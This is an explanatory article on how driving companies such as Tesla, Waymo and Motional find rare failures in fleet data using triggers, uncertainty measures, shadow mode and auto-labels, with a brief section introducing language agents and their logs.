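# Mining rare failures from driving fleets, and what it suggests for correcting language agents

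## What is a fleet-learning loop?

A fleet-learning loop is a procedure for improving driving software with recordings from the cars that already run it. A company looks for moments when the software went wrong, gathers more of the same kind, trains the software on corrected versions of them and installs the result in the cars. It then repeats the process with new recordings from those cars. Tesla's engineers call their version the data engine, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, calls its version a data flywheel. The fleet is all the cars in use that run a company's driving software and can send data back. A log is the stored record of what a system sensed or read, what it did and what happened next.

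Companies go to this trouble because the software learns very little from most driving. *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail*, by the driver-assistance company Mobileye, describes driving as mostly highways, clear weather and predictable traffic, with a skid or a flooded intersection appearing only a handful of times in the data. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together account for much of the risk. If there were a thousand such kinds, and a car met each one once in a million miles on average, it would meet one of them about every thousand miles.

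### What a driving model does and how it learns

A driving model turns sensor readings into driving commands. In the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI, describes a model that takes in seven or eight five-megapixel camera streams, the route, and the car's speed and other motion data. Thirty seconds of this can come to about two billion tokens, the small pieces into which a network divides its input. The model outputs roughly two tokens, for the next steering and acceleration commands.

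Tesla uses a single network for the whole job of driving, a design engineers call end-to-end. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Wayve and Waabi among the other companies building such systems. Waymo began with many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turns green, and has since moved to fewer, larger ones. Its cars use detailed maps and carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) adds that a separate safety system in the car checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws.

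The system's design affects where engineers can see a mistake. If one model detects objects and another plans the route, an engineer can check the first model's output and find a box labeled "cyclist" around something else. An end-to-end network doesn't have to produce such boxes, so the same mistake may show up only as braking for no visible reason. Elluswamy says engineers can also prompt Tesla's network for the objects around the car and an explanation in plain language, though the car acts only on the control outputs.

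In either design, the model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, explained the training to investors in *Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*. The computer receives an image as a grid of brightness values. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are random too. Training requires labeled examples. An example might be one camera image, and its label is the answer the network should have given, such as the lane lines a person has traced with a mouse.

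For each example the training program computes a loss, a number that grows as the prediction departs from the label. When the network chooses among categories, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. Suppose it sees a bicycle strapped to a car and gives 90% to "cyclist" and 10% to "part of a car". The loss is −ln 0.10, about 2.30. The program next works out the gradient, which tells it for every weight how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and it moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

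new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that the engineers choose. After one step, the probability of the right answer might be 12% and the loss 2.12. The program repeats this step millions of times across all the examples.

An example that the network already gets right changes it very little. When the network gives the right answer a probability of 99%, the loss is 0.01, and the push on that answer's score is one ninetieth of what it was at 10%. Motional, another developer of driverless cars, wrote in *Learning With Every Mile Driven* (2021) that past a certain point one more example of an ordinary sedan improves detection only marginally, while a single example of a racing trike from the Las Vegas Strip may help a great deal.

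Sometimes no one has to label the data by hand. When a person drives, the path the car took is a record of what to do in that scene, and the loss can measure the gap between the predicted path and the driven one. Karpathy called this imitation learning and added that Tesla might want to imitate only its better drivers.

A network is therefore limited by its training examples. Karpathy described a lane detector trained on randomly chosen images, most of which show a straight highway. Given a curving residential street, it may predict that the lane runs straight on. Engineers can't tell the network that the painted lines matter and the tree on the left does not; labelled data, he said, is "the only tool in the toolbox". A person who has seen one Japanese spaniel can recognise others, but a network of the kind he described needs thousands of pictures of them in different poses and light. So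 a company that finds one failure has to find many more like it.

### Assisted and driverless cars

How a failure gets noticed depends on who is responsible for the driving. *Levels of Automation*, from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sorts cars into six levels. At Level 2 the system steers, accelerates and brakes continuously, but the human remains fully responsible: "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system is fully responsible within a limited service area, and the people inside are passengers. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which customers use in their own cars, is Level 2 driver assistance. Waymo's robotaxis operate at Level 4.

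The assisted fleet is much larger. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reported that it was driving roughly 29 million miles a day in late April 2026. Waymo counted a total of 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Tesla's robotaxis passed 10 million miles in December, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, though it was unclear whether that total includes miles with a human supervisor.

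Supervised and driverless miles yield different information. When a human driver takes the wheel, the intervention marks when the car made a mistake and shows what a person would have done instead, but it also prevents anyone from seeing how the mistake would have ended. Without a driver, the car carries out its decision and the outcome can be observed. Waymo argues that supervised miles and simulation are no substitute for driverless miles, because humans "might unconsciously smooth over" novel situations. The argument is plausible, but it also favours Waymo, which has the most driverless miles, just as Karpathy's praise of fleet size favoured Tesla.

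### Once round the loop

A car might come up behind a hatchback with a bicycle on its rear rack, detect a car and a cyclist, and brake hard for a cyclist who isn't there. Tesla had a similar problem. Karpathy said that when he joined, the network detected the car and the bicycle separately in such a scene, but the software that planned the car's movements needed to treat them as a single object.

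The first step is to notice a failure. In an assisted car, the driver may press the accelerator to override the braking. A trigger, a small piece of software that decides which moments to keep, then saves the clip and sends it to the company. In a driverless car, a passenger or another model may flag the problem. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system named the Critic that goes through driving logs and picks out problematic scenes.

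Engineers then collect more examples of the same kind. Random images from the fleet would mostly show highway, so Tesla built a machine-learning tool that searches the fleet for images similar to a given one. Karpathy showed six of its results, all of bicycles on the backs of cars. A careful team would also want pictures of cyclists riding close behind cars, because the network could otherwise learn to ignore any bicycle near a bumper.

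Annotators then label the images, marking each car and its bicycle as one car. This is slow and expensive, so engineers avoid it when the recording already contains the answer. To teach a network to predict other cars cutting in, for example, Tesla collected clips in which a car had moved into the lane ahead, rewound them, and labeled that car as one that would cut in, say, 1.3 seconds later. This produced about half a million labeled images without a human annotator.

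The team adds the new images to the old training set, often with extra weight on the rare ones, and retrains the network on the combined set. Karpathy said that the bicycle detector improved and that this "sort of fixed that problem", but he gave no error rates from before or after the retraining.

Testing should supply that figure. The clip that started the search goes into a permanent test set of past failures, which every later version of the network has to pass. Elluswamy showed an example from Tesla in which engineers took a year-old failure, where the car came too close to a pedestrian, and reran the scene in simulation with the newest network, which moved aside much earlier. A network can get better at bicycle racks but worse at something else, so Motional required a new model to improve both on a set of scenes dedicated to the problem and on the company's data as a whole before putting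 it in its cars.

Then the company releases the new network, sometimes first in shadow mode, in which the network makes predictions on the road but does not control the car. The team keeps monitoring the fleet, because a fix can introduce new errors. After training on a thousand loaded bicycle racks, for example, the network may merge a real cyclist with the car in front of her, which is a worse error than the one the team set out to fix. The team therefore usually has to run the loop more than once. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* reports that Tesla ran it seven times before the first release of a camera-only Autopilot, and ended with a million ten-second videos.

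### Why the size of the fleet matters

The expected number of rare events in a week is the rate per mile times the miles driven. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (October 2025) estimated that Waymo's fleet had 2,000 vehicles and drove about two million miles a week, or a thousand miles per car. At that mileage, an event that happens once per million miles would occur about twice a week. If such events occur independently, the chance of a week without any is e⁻², or about 14%.

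Ten test cars that each drive just as much cover 10,000 miles a week and would encounter the event once in a hundred weeks on average. There is about a 59% chance that a year passes without it, and the engineers may never learn that the problem exists.

The gap matters even more at the collecting step, which needs many examples. By March 2026, Waymo was driving over four million miles a week (Waymo, 2026). The table shows how long each fleet would take to encounter a thousand instances of an event that occurs once per million miles.

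| Fleet | Miles per week | Events per week | Time to 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten test cars (invented) | 10,000 | 0.01 | about 1,900 years |
| Waymo, October 2025 (NHTSA) | 2 million | 2 | almost 10 years |
| Waymo, March 2026 (Waymo) | 4 million | 4 | almost 5 years |
| Tesla, supervised, April 2026 (Electrek) | about 200 million | about 200 | 5 weeks |

*Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. At a thousand miles per car, the larger fleet would gather its thousand events in about a year. A company that relies on road driving for every example will still wait too long for the rarest ones, which is partly why Waymo also creates rare events in simulation.

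The real waits will usually be longer, because the table assumes that somebody notices every event and that events are spread evenly over the map. A car in Phoenix, for example, will not meet a snowplough however far it drives. A large fleet has also not been enough to put a company ahead in driverless operation. In the spring of 2026 Tesla's supervised fleet drove about fifty times as many miles as Waymo's cars, yet Waymo has driven far more miles without a driver. This record does not support Karpathy's 2019 claim to investors that the rate of progress is "really just proportional" to how often a fleet encounters rare events. The two companies also differ in sensors, maps and business plans, so the comparison cannot isolate the value of data.

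### Language agents

Language agents, like cars, are AI systems that act in large numbers and leave logs. A language agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as a browser or a code editor. A tool call is a short structured message, such as a request for all flights to Lisbon on Friday. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next step. The full record of one task, with its messages, tool calls, results and any visible reasoning, is called a trajectory. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a log viewer that breaks an agent's session into individual model responses and tool calls, each with its start time, end time and data. Even a complete record can fail to show whether the task succeeded. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent may end by telling the user that the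 booking is done, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

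## How does a car decide which moments to send back?

A fleet records far more driving than its owner can upload. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy described reducing "500 years of driving", more than Tesla could ever store, to the part worth training on. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that the fleet produces this much every day, which is about 4.4 million hours. Most of it is probably people driving for themselves, because even the 29 million miles a day that Full Self-Driving covered in April 2026 would take only about a million hours at 30 miles per hour.

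Tesla's fleet produces too much data for the company to collect everything and sort it later. According to Dynamically Typed, the million ten-second clips in Tesla's 2021 training set took up 1.5 petabytes, or about 1.5 gigabytes per clip. At that rate, one day of the fleet's driving would take up roughly 2.4 exabytes, almost 1,600 times the size of the 2021 set. Carmakers used to record large volumes first and evaluate them afterwards in a data centre. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) argues that the vehicle should select data as it records, so that nobody has to store or transmit the rest.

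### Rules written by hand

The simplest triggers compare something the car already measures with a fixed limit. A car might save the last few seconds of video whenever the driver takes over, the car brakes hard or the steering wheel turns past a certain angle. Crash recorders work the same way. These rules need almost no computing power, which matters because they share a small computer with the driving software.

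These rules catch many moments that don't matter. A driver may take over because she has reached her parking space, or brake hard because she noticed a red light late. The rules also miss any failure that neither the driver nor the car reacts to. If a car passes too close to a pedestrian at a steady speed, its brakes and steering show nothing unusual.

Tesla's fleet was running 221 hand-written triggers in 2021, according to Dynamically Typed's report of a talk Karpathy gave that year. The triggers helped produce the million clips, which contain six billion labeled objects and add up to 116 days of driving. By Elluswamy's figure, the fleet now drives that much in under a minute. Elluswamy gave no newer count of triggers, but he named three ways of choosing moments: explicit triggers, small networks that look for particular scenarios, and comparisons of the model's predictions with what then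 happened.

Someone has to write each rule. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) proposes having a language model do part of this work by turning an engineer's request into a trigger that the car can run. But some scenes are hard to express as limits on speed or braking. For example, no single measurement in the car distinguishes a tunnel exit from a bridge, or a bicycle on a rack from one with a rider.

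### Tesla's trigger classifier

Tesla has patented a trigger that learns from examples to detect scenes like these. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025) describes how to build one. Tesla applied for this European patent in 2019 and received it in May 2025. For example, the driving network might have trouble at tunnel exits, where the camera goes from darkness into glare.

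Engineers first gather a small set of images, some showing tunnel exits and some not. Karpathy mentions sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 examples. That is too few to teach a large network to recognise tunnel exits from scratch, so the trigger uses the network already running in the car, which has learned a great deal about roads.

A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list, and the last layer gives the answers, such as where the lane lines are. An intermediate layer often holds information that the final answers leave out. In one of Karpathy's examples, the second-to-last layer produces 64 numbers and the last produces only 32. Those 64 numbers may differ between a tunnel exit and an open road even if the network was never trained to identify tunnel exits.

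The engineers run their example images through a copy of the car's network and keep the numbers from one intermediate layer. They then train a small classifier to separate the tunnel exits from the rest using those numbers alone. It can be a small neural network or a support vector machine, a standard method that looks for the widest gap between two groups of points. In the simplest case the result is one weight for each number and a constant:

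score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the layer's outputs, w₁ to wₙ are the weights and b is the constant. If the layer has 1,024 outputs, the trigger needs about a thousand multiplications per image, far fewer than the driving network already performs. Engineers can also try several layers and keep the one with the best balance of accuracy and computation.

Next they choose the conditions for saving a clip. Each image might get a score from −1 (clearly not a tunnel exit) to 1 (clearly a tunnel exit). With a threshold of 0.5, an image that scores 0.7 passes. Filters can restrict the trigger further, for example to dawn and dusk, to one type of road, or to the moments after a driver has switched off automated driving. To avoid near-duplicates, a car might save at most one clip every 30 minutes, and only after 20 minutes of driving. Alternatively, it might keep only the highest-scoring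 image from the same place within ten minutes.

Tesla can then send the trigger to cars over Wi-Fi or a cellular network as a small file. The driving software doesn't change, so the company doesn't have to go through the slow process of testing and releasing a new version. In Karpathy's example, a trigger for cobblestone streets starts to bring in images within minutes. A car might hold 50 to 100 of these classifiers and run 20 to 40 at a time, switching on the one for tunnel exits, for example, when the map shows a tunnel ahead.

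When an image passes, the car uploads it with the score, time, place, speed, steering angle and other data. Some uploads will be false matches, so a person or a larger, more accurate model checks them. After the company retrains the driving network on the confirmed images, the old triggers may stop working because the new network's intermediate layers produce different numbers. Engineers can retrain the triggers on the new network, using the original examples and those the first version found.

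A classifier trained on a few hundred images will mostly find more images like those. If every example shows a tunnel exit in sunshine, it may miss one in a snowstorm. The patent's partial remedy is that when several cars report the same thing from one place, the server can request images from other cars nearby, even if their scores fall below the threshold. This brings in images taken from odd angles or with the object half hidden, which the classifier would have rejected.

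The remedy doesn't address repetition across the fleet, because the trigger scores each image by itself. The ten-thousandth image of a sunny tunnel exit scores as high as the first. Reis and colleagues propose that cars keep a running summary of what the dataset already contains and score each new image by how much it would fill a gap. They leave building and testing this to future work.

The patent lists options but gives no measurements of how many tunnel exits such a trigger finds or misses. It also doesn't establish which of them Tesla uses, though Elluswamy's "small neural networks targeting specific scenarios" fit the description.

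### Measuring uncertainty

A tunnel trigger is useful only after someone has noticed that tunnels are a problem, but an uncertainty trigger doesn't require anyone to identify the problem first. It saves the moments when the network's probabilities don't clearly favor one answer, on the theory that the network would learn most from labels for those moments. Researchers call this active learning because the model helps choose its training data.

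The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a cyclist at a given spot in the image, and a network that gives "yes" the probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With two possible answers, entropy reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the probability p of one answer is 0.5. It falls to 0.47 bits when p is 0.9 and 0.08 bits when p is 0.99. With more than two possible answers, entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them.

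Entropy alone can't distinguish two situations that call for different responses. A model may assign even odds to a dark shape 200 metres away in fog being a cyclist or a bush. A label would hardly help, because the image doesn't contain the answer and no amount of training will settle it. The model may produce the same odds for a cargo bike in full daylight only because its training set had no cargo bikes, and there a label would help a great deal.

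To tell them apart, engineers can train an ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) explains that the networks converge where training data is plentiful and disagree where it is sparse. This happens because the data largely determines the answer only when there are enough examples. Otherwise, the networks can settle on different answers.

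Mutual information puts a number on the disagreement. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average of the separate entropies:

MI = H(average of p₁ … pₙ) − average of H(p₁) … H(pₙ)

Suppose three models give "cyclist" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Their separate entropies are 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.65. The difference, 0.35 bits, measures their disagreement. If all three models give 0.5, the average prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but so does each separate prediction, so the disagreement is zero. A trigger that used only the average prediction would treat the two cases alike.

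| Three models' probabilities | Average prediction | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The third row shows a weakness of mutual information. That row scores about the same as the first, although two of its three models are certain and the averaged prediction leans clearly towards "no". *Diffusion-Driven Two-Stage Active Learning for Low-Budget Semantic Segmentation* (2025) objects that disagreement leaves out how confident the models are, and adds a separate entropy term to the score.

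A camera image contains many possible objects, so the software also has to combine many scores into one. Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA compared two ways of doing this in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (2020). Taking the highest score means one odd patch can set the score for the whole image, while taking the average can rank a crowded street of slightly uncertain objects above an otherwise empty road with one very uncertain object. They also found that neighbouring video frames tend to score alike, so a list of the most uncertain images can fill up with copies of one scene.

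Ensembles take a lot of computing to run in a car, since eight networks need roughly eight times as much as one. Haussmann and colleagues used theirs on images that cars had already collected. The experiments below also select from stored data, so they test whether uncertain moments are worth having, but not how well a car could pick them out as it drives.

### Do uncertain moments make good training data?

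In a recent experiment, choosing the moments a driving model was least certain about worked worse than choosing at random. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that chooses among 16,384 possible paths on 1,000 ten-second clips. They then used several methods to pick further clips from a pool of 31,539 and retrained the model on each selection. One method took the clips with the highest entropy over the possible paths, and another picked at random. The researchers' own method grouped the clips by city, used small trial runs to estimate how much more data from each city would help, and drew from whichever city had the largest estimated gain.

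They scored each model on separate test scenes with a measure that combines nine driving rules, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. The starting model scored 72.0.

| Clips added | Random choice | Highest entropy | Dimlioglu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 72.8 | 70.8 | 77.4 |
| 1,000 | 75.8 | 71.1 | 81.7 |
| 4,000 | 80.4 | 73.5 | 84.3 |

Adding the first 1,000 high-entropy clips made the model slightly worse. It needed 8,000 clips chosen by entropy to match its performance with 4,000 chosen at random. These figures are averages over two or three training runs, but the gap at 4,000 clips was about seven points, far larger than the variation between runs. On a second dataset, which its makers had already filtered for difficult scenes, choosing by entropy again did worse than choosing at random, by less than a point.

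The experiment doesn't isolate the cause. One possibility is that entropy over paths is often high where several paths are equally good, as on a wide, empty road where a car could keep slightly left or right. Training on the path the recorded driver took then corrects no mistake.

In *IDEAL-M3D*, Meier, Günther and colleagues (2025) trained networks to locate cars in three dimensions from a single camera image, and used disagreement within an ensemble to pick which objects people would label. The ensemble disagreed most about the depth of distant cars, so it kept picking those, and labeling them did little to improve the network on nearer cars. On KITTI, a German driving dataset, accuracy averaged 9.07 over the course of labeling, against 13.53 for random picks. On Waymo's dataset, disagreement did better than random picks, averaging 8.79 against 8.19. Meier and colleagues suspect this is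 because Waymo's images are video frames taken 0.3 seconds apart, so a random sample contains many near-copies.

Selecting samples by uncertainty can work when engineers correct for such biases. *HeAL3D* (Rivera, Prabhakaran and Lienkamp, 2025) added an object's distance and the number of laser points on it to the uncertainty score. On KITTI, training on 24% of the samples then gave the same accuracy as training on the full dataset.

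Selection by an ensemble can also work when engineers have already narrowed the search. Haussmann and colleagues wanted to detect pedestrians and cyclists better at night, and used the recordings' metadata to shortlist two million night images. An ensemble of eight networks picked 19,000 of them, and human experts picked another 19,000. On test images from both selections, training on the ensemble's images raised precision for bicycles by 5.9%, against 1.4% for the experts' images. This test favoured the ensemble, because it had picked half of the test images itself. On the experts' test images alone, the gains for bicycles were 3.2% with the ensemble's selection and 2.3% with the experts', and the gains for people were about equal. The experiment did not compare either selection with a random one, but matching experts without their labour is already useful.

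Even when a network has good reason to be uncertain, the uncertainty may not affect how the car should drive. For example, the network may be unsure whether an object on the pavement is a bin or a mailbox, but the car should drive past it either way. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) therefore proposes checking whether resolving the uncertainty would change the planned path. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined the 100 most uncertain moments of a simulated drive, which gives an idea of what an uncertainty trigger would collect. In 83 of them the car was interacting with other road users, and in the other 17 there was no apparent reason for the uncertainty. Seven of the 100 involved a collision and another nine involved other unsafe behaviour, so at least in this simulation, most of the uncertain moments were not failures.

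### Confident mistakes

An uncertainty trigger also misses failures in which the network is sure of a wrong answer, because entropy and mutual information depend only on the predictions, not on the right answer. Suppose three networks all give "cyclist" a probability of 99% for the bicycle on the back of a car, as in the last row of the ensemble table above. The entropy is 0.08 bits and the disagreement is zero, the same as for a real cyclist whom all three detect with the same confidence.

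Yet the network would learn most from this image. It gave the correct label a probability of only 0.01, so its loss would be −ln 0.01, or 4.6, compared with 0.69 if it had given even odds. A list sorted by uncertainty puts the image near the bottom because the network is confident in its wrong answer.

Adding more networks to the ensemble doesn't solve the problem if they all learn from the same data. If every bicycle in the training set had a rider, each network can learn that a bicycle means a cyclist, whatever weights it started from. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* warns that a vehicle hidden from the cameras behind another may also cause no disagreement, because the visible scene can be simple for the ensemble to predict.

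Selecting examples by uncertainty can even make an existing blind spot worse. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) tested this with text, using categories that made up about 1% of a collection and starting sets that left out part of the category. In the task where the omission mattered, selection by uncertainty reinforced it by repeatedly choosing examples near those already labeled and missing the rest of the category. Discriminative active learning, which selects examples unlike the ones already labeled, corrected the bias without a significant loss of overall accuracy. Driving images may behave differently, but a trigger that starts from a few hundred pictures runs the same risk.

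Some confident mistakes still reach the company through simpler triggers, such as a rule that saves a clip whenever the driver overrides the car.

### Why most uploads can be false alarms

Even an accurate trigger will mostly send back the wrong thing if the event is rare enough. Suppose engineers are looking for something that appears in one frame out of ten million. Their trigger has a recall of 90%, meaning that it catches nine out of ten real cases, and it raises one false alarm per 100,000 other frames. In a billion frames there are 100 real cases, of which the trigger catches 90. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms. The share of uploads that are real is

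90 / (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

Better recall hardly changes this. Even if the trigger caught all 100 cases, only 1% of its uploads would be real. Cutting false alarms to one in a million frames would increase that share to about 8%. For half the uploads to be real, the trigger could produce only one false alarm in about 11 million frames.

Adding a filter is often an easier way to raise the share of uploads that are real. If a map or another sensor can rule out 99% of the frames without losing any real cases, only ten million of the billion remain. The trigger still catches 90 cases but raises just 100 false alarms, so 47% of the uploads are real. It therefore makes sense to run a tunnel-exit trigger only near tunnels.

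It may be acceptable for only 0.9% of the clips to be real examples. If a reviewer needs ten seconds per clip, 10,090 clips take 28 hours, a reasonable amount of time for finding 90 examples of something so rare. The volume is harder to manage. At ten frames per second, Tesla's fleet would process a billion frames in about nine minutes, and a trigger running in every car would produce about 1.6 million false uploads a day. Limiting each car to one clip per 30 minutes would make little difference if the false alarms were spread evenly, because each car would raise one only about every three hours. Tesla would do better to raise the threshold or send the trigger to a small part of the fleet.

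Broader searches are easier. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), Waymo searched for many kinds of difficult scenes, and reviewers kept about 30% of those that the automatic search flagged.

Engineers can measure false alarms by looking at the uploads. They can't measure recall this way, because the missed cases stay in the cars. They can test the trigger on labeled examples, but these often come from the same source as the examples that trained it, and a snowy tunnel exit may be absent from both. Checking rejected frames at random is impractical, because with ten missed cases in a billion frames, a reviewer would have to look at about 100 million to find one.

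## How can mistakes be noticed when nobody has marked them?

When a network is confident but wrong, its output doesn't reveal the mistake, so engineers have to compare that output with something else and save the cases where the two disagree. They can compare it with what a human driver did, what a larger model finds in the recording afterwards, or the rating from a model trained to recognise poor driving. A disagreement doesn't show which of the two is wrong, and the comparison misses any mistake that both make.

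### Comparing the model with the driver

In shadow mode, the driving model plans a path from the live camera images while a person drives the car. The software stores the plan, waits a few seconds and compares it with the path the car took.

A simple comparison measures the distance d between the planned and actual positions at several moments and takes the average:

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second, about 34 miles per hour, approaches a parked van just as the van's door opens. The model plans to continue straight at the same speed, reaching 15, 30 and 45 metres ahead after one, two and three seconds. The driver slows down and steers left. At those times she is 14, 27 and 39 metres ahead, and 0.3, 1 and 1.5 metres to the left of the planned path. The gaps between the planned and actual positions are 1.0, 3.2 and 6.2 metres, averaging 3.5 metres.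 With a threshold of 2 metres, the car saves the clip.

The same threshold works badly in other situations:

| What the driver does | Gap after 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Average | Saved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes and steers around the van door | 1.0 m | 3.2 m | 6.2 m | 3.5 m | Yes |
| Drives 10% slower than planned on an empty road | 1.5 m | 3.0 m | 4.5 m | 3.0 m | Yes |
| Gives a cyclist an extra metre of room | 0.2 m | 0.6 m | 1.0 m | 0.6 m | No |

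The driver on the empty road was in no hurry, but the model in the last row would have passed a metre closer to a cyclist. Engineers could set a tighter limit for sideways gaps, but then the car would also save a clip whenever a driver drifted slightly within her lane.

Predictions about other cars, such as whether one will cut in, are easier to check because the driver's own choices matter much less. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019) reports that Karpathy explained to investors how Tesla finds such "inaccuracies" and uses them to improve the network.

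### Tesla's use of shadow mode

Tesla first described shadow mode in September 2016 as a way to solve a narrow problem. On radar, a bridge or an overhead sign can look like an obstacle in the road. According to the company's post, reproduced in Tech Insider's *Upgrading Autopilot*, cars would at first only record where such objects stood. They would compare when they would have braked with what the driver did, and upload the result. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to a list of harmless ones. The cars would begin to brake, gently, only once the data showed that false alarms would be rare. Shadow mode suits this problem well because passing safely under a bridge shows that braking was unnecessary.

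A month later Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced a more ambitious plan to have new cars gather data on when the software might have avoided or caused an accident if it had been driving (Chapman, 2016, *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars*).

Tesla later presented shadow mode to regulators as an advantage over ordinary road testing. Automotive Testing Technology International quoted its letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles in February 2018. Tesla wrote that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars ran features in the background, which let it compare those features with "how drivers actually drive". It had no disengagements (moments when a human takes over from the driving software, or the software hands over) to report for 2017, because it had done no autonomous testing on California's public roads that year.

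Tesla used the term more broadly in its letter for the following year. In the passage Electrek quoted, "shadow mode" could also mean receiving data about road situations that Tesla was targeting. A tunnel-exit trigger collects this kind of data, so some of the clips from the seven shadow-mode rounds that Dynamically Typed reported may have come from targeted requests rather than disagreements with a driver.

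Musk also told investors in 2019 that the network learns both when Autopilot is on and when it is off, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019). The learning happens when Tesla retrains the network, so the copy in each car doesn't change as the car drives.

Accounts differ on how the cars run a silent model. *Autonomous vehicle training & Tesla's data engine explained*, by the electronics distributor Arrow, describes one onboard computer that drives and another that constantly runs in shadow mode. Elluswamy (2026) instead said in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* that two chips hold copies of the networks, check each other and normally work together, and that either can drive the car if the other fails. Tesla could still test a silent model while a person drives, when the chips have less to do.

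### When the driver is a poor guide

When the driver and the model disagree, the driver may be the one who made the mistake. Suppose each chooses badly in 10 of every 10,000 comparable moments, but rarely at the same time. The model is then wrong in half of the disagreements that involve a mistake. If it improves to one bad choice in 10,000, that share falls to one in eleven, and reviewers spend most of their time on human errors. Tesla may already have this problem. Elluswamy calls some humans "dangerous drivers" and says that driving with Full Self-Driving is twice as safe as driving manually, although that is Tesla's own figure and includes the help of a supervising human. According to Arrow, Tesla checks that a discrepancy didn't come from poor human driving before it asks the fleet for more examples.

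When the driver and the model make the same mistake, such as rolling through a stop sign, their paths match and the comparison misses it. This is a particular risk for a model that learned by imitating people.

When a driver and the model disagree, often neither is wrong. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy says that a car can approach an obstacle quickly and brake late, or brake earlier for a smoother ride. He also shows a car crossing into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. A driver who went slowly through the puddle would have been several metres from the model's path, but an engineer would learn little from the clip.

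Nobody sees what would have happened with the model in control, either. When a driver brakes and the model's plan doesn't call for braking, the model might have hit something, or it might have braked half a second later and stopped comfortably. So shadow mode can show that braking was unnecessary, as with Tesla's bridges, but it can't by itself show how many accidents the software would have caused.

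Shadow mode can also miss small errors that build up. Suppose a model drifts ten centimetres towards the kerb every second. Each new plan starts from the driver's position, so the average gap over three seconds is only 20 centimetres, far below the threshold. If the model were driving and didn't correct itself, the car would be a metre off course after ten seconds, perhaps in a position that its training examples never covered. Elluswamy warns of a similar problem in open-loop tests, where a recording plays on regardless of what the model does. Results there "might look amazing" but not carry over to the road.

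*A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) proposes using simulation to supply the missing outcome. The driving software replaces one human-driven car in recorded traffic. When its behaviour departs from the human's by more than a set threshold, the other road users start reacting to it. To find out what caused the difference, engineers can also rerun the scene from the point where the two paths still agreed, with more aggressive traffic, for example. The answer is only as reliable as the simulated drivers. Engineers also need a realistic model of the car's sensors, because the recordings contain the paths of road users but not what the sensors would have picked up.

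### Checking with hindsight

Some mistakes can be found without deciding how the car should have driven. For example, the rest of the recording often shows whether a pedestrian was on the crossing. Engineers can process the recording with a model that is too large and slow to run in a car. They call its description of the scene an auto-label.

The large model's main advantage is that it can use later frames. Suppose a cyclist waiting at a junction 80 metres away reflects only five of the car's laser points. Four seconds later, the car, driving at 15 metres per second, is 20 metres from her, and she reflects about 80 points, because the number of points falls roughly with the square of the distance. The model can recognise her in the later frames and trace her position back to the frame where she reflected only five points.

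Motional's *Mining For Scenarios To Help Better Train Our AVs* (2022) explains how the company uses its driving logs to find the car's errors. The logs contain the raw sensor data and the car's intermediate results, such as the objects it detected, the paths it predicted for them and what it planned to do. Motional's offline system labels the raw data again, and the pipeline compares these labels with the car's results. An object that appears only in the offline labels is counted as a missed detection, and Motional collects these cases into a training dataset.

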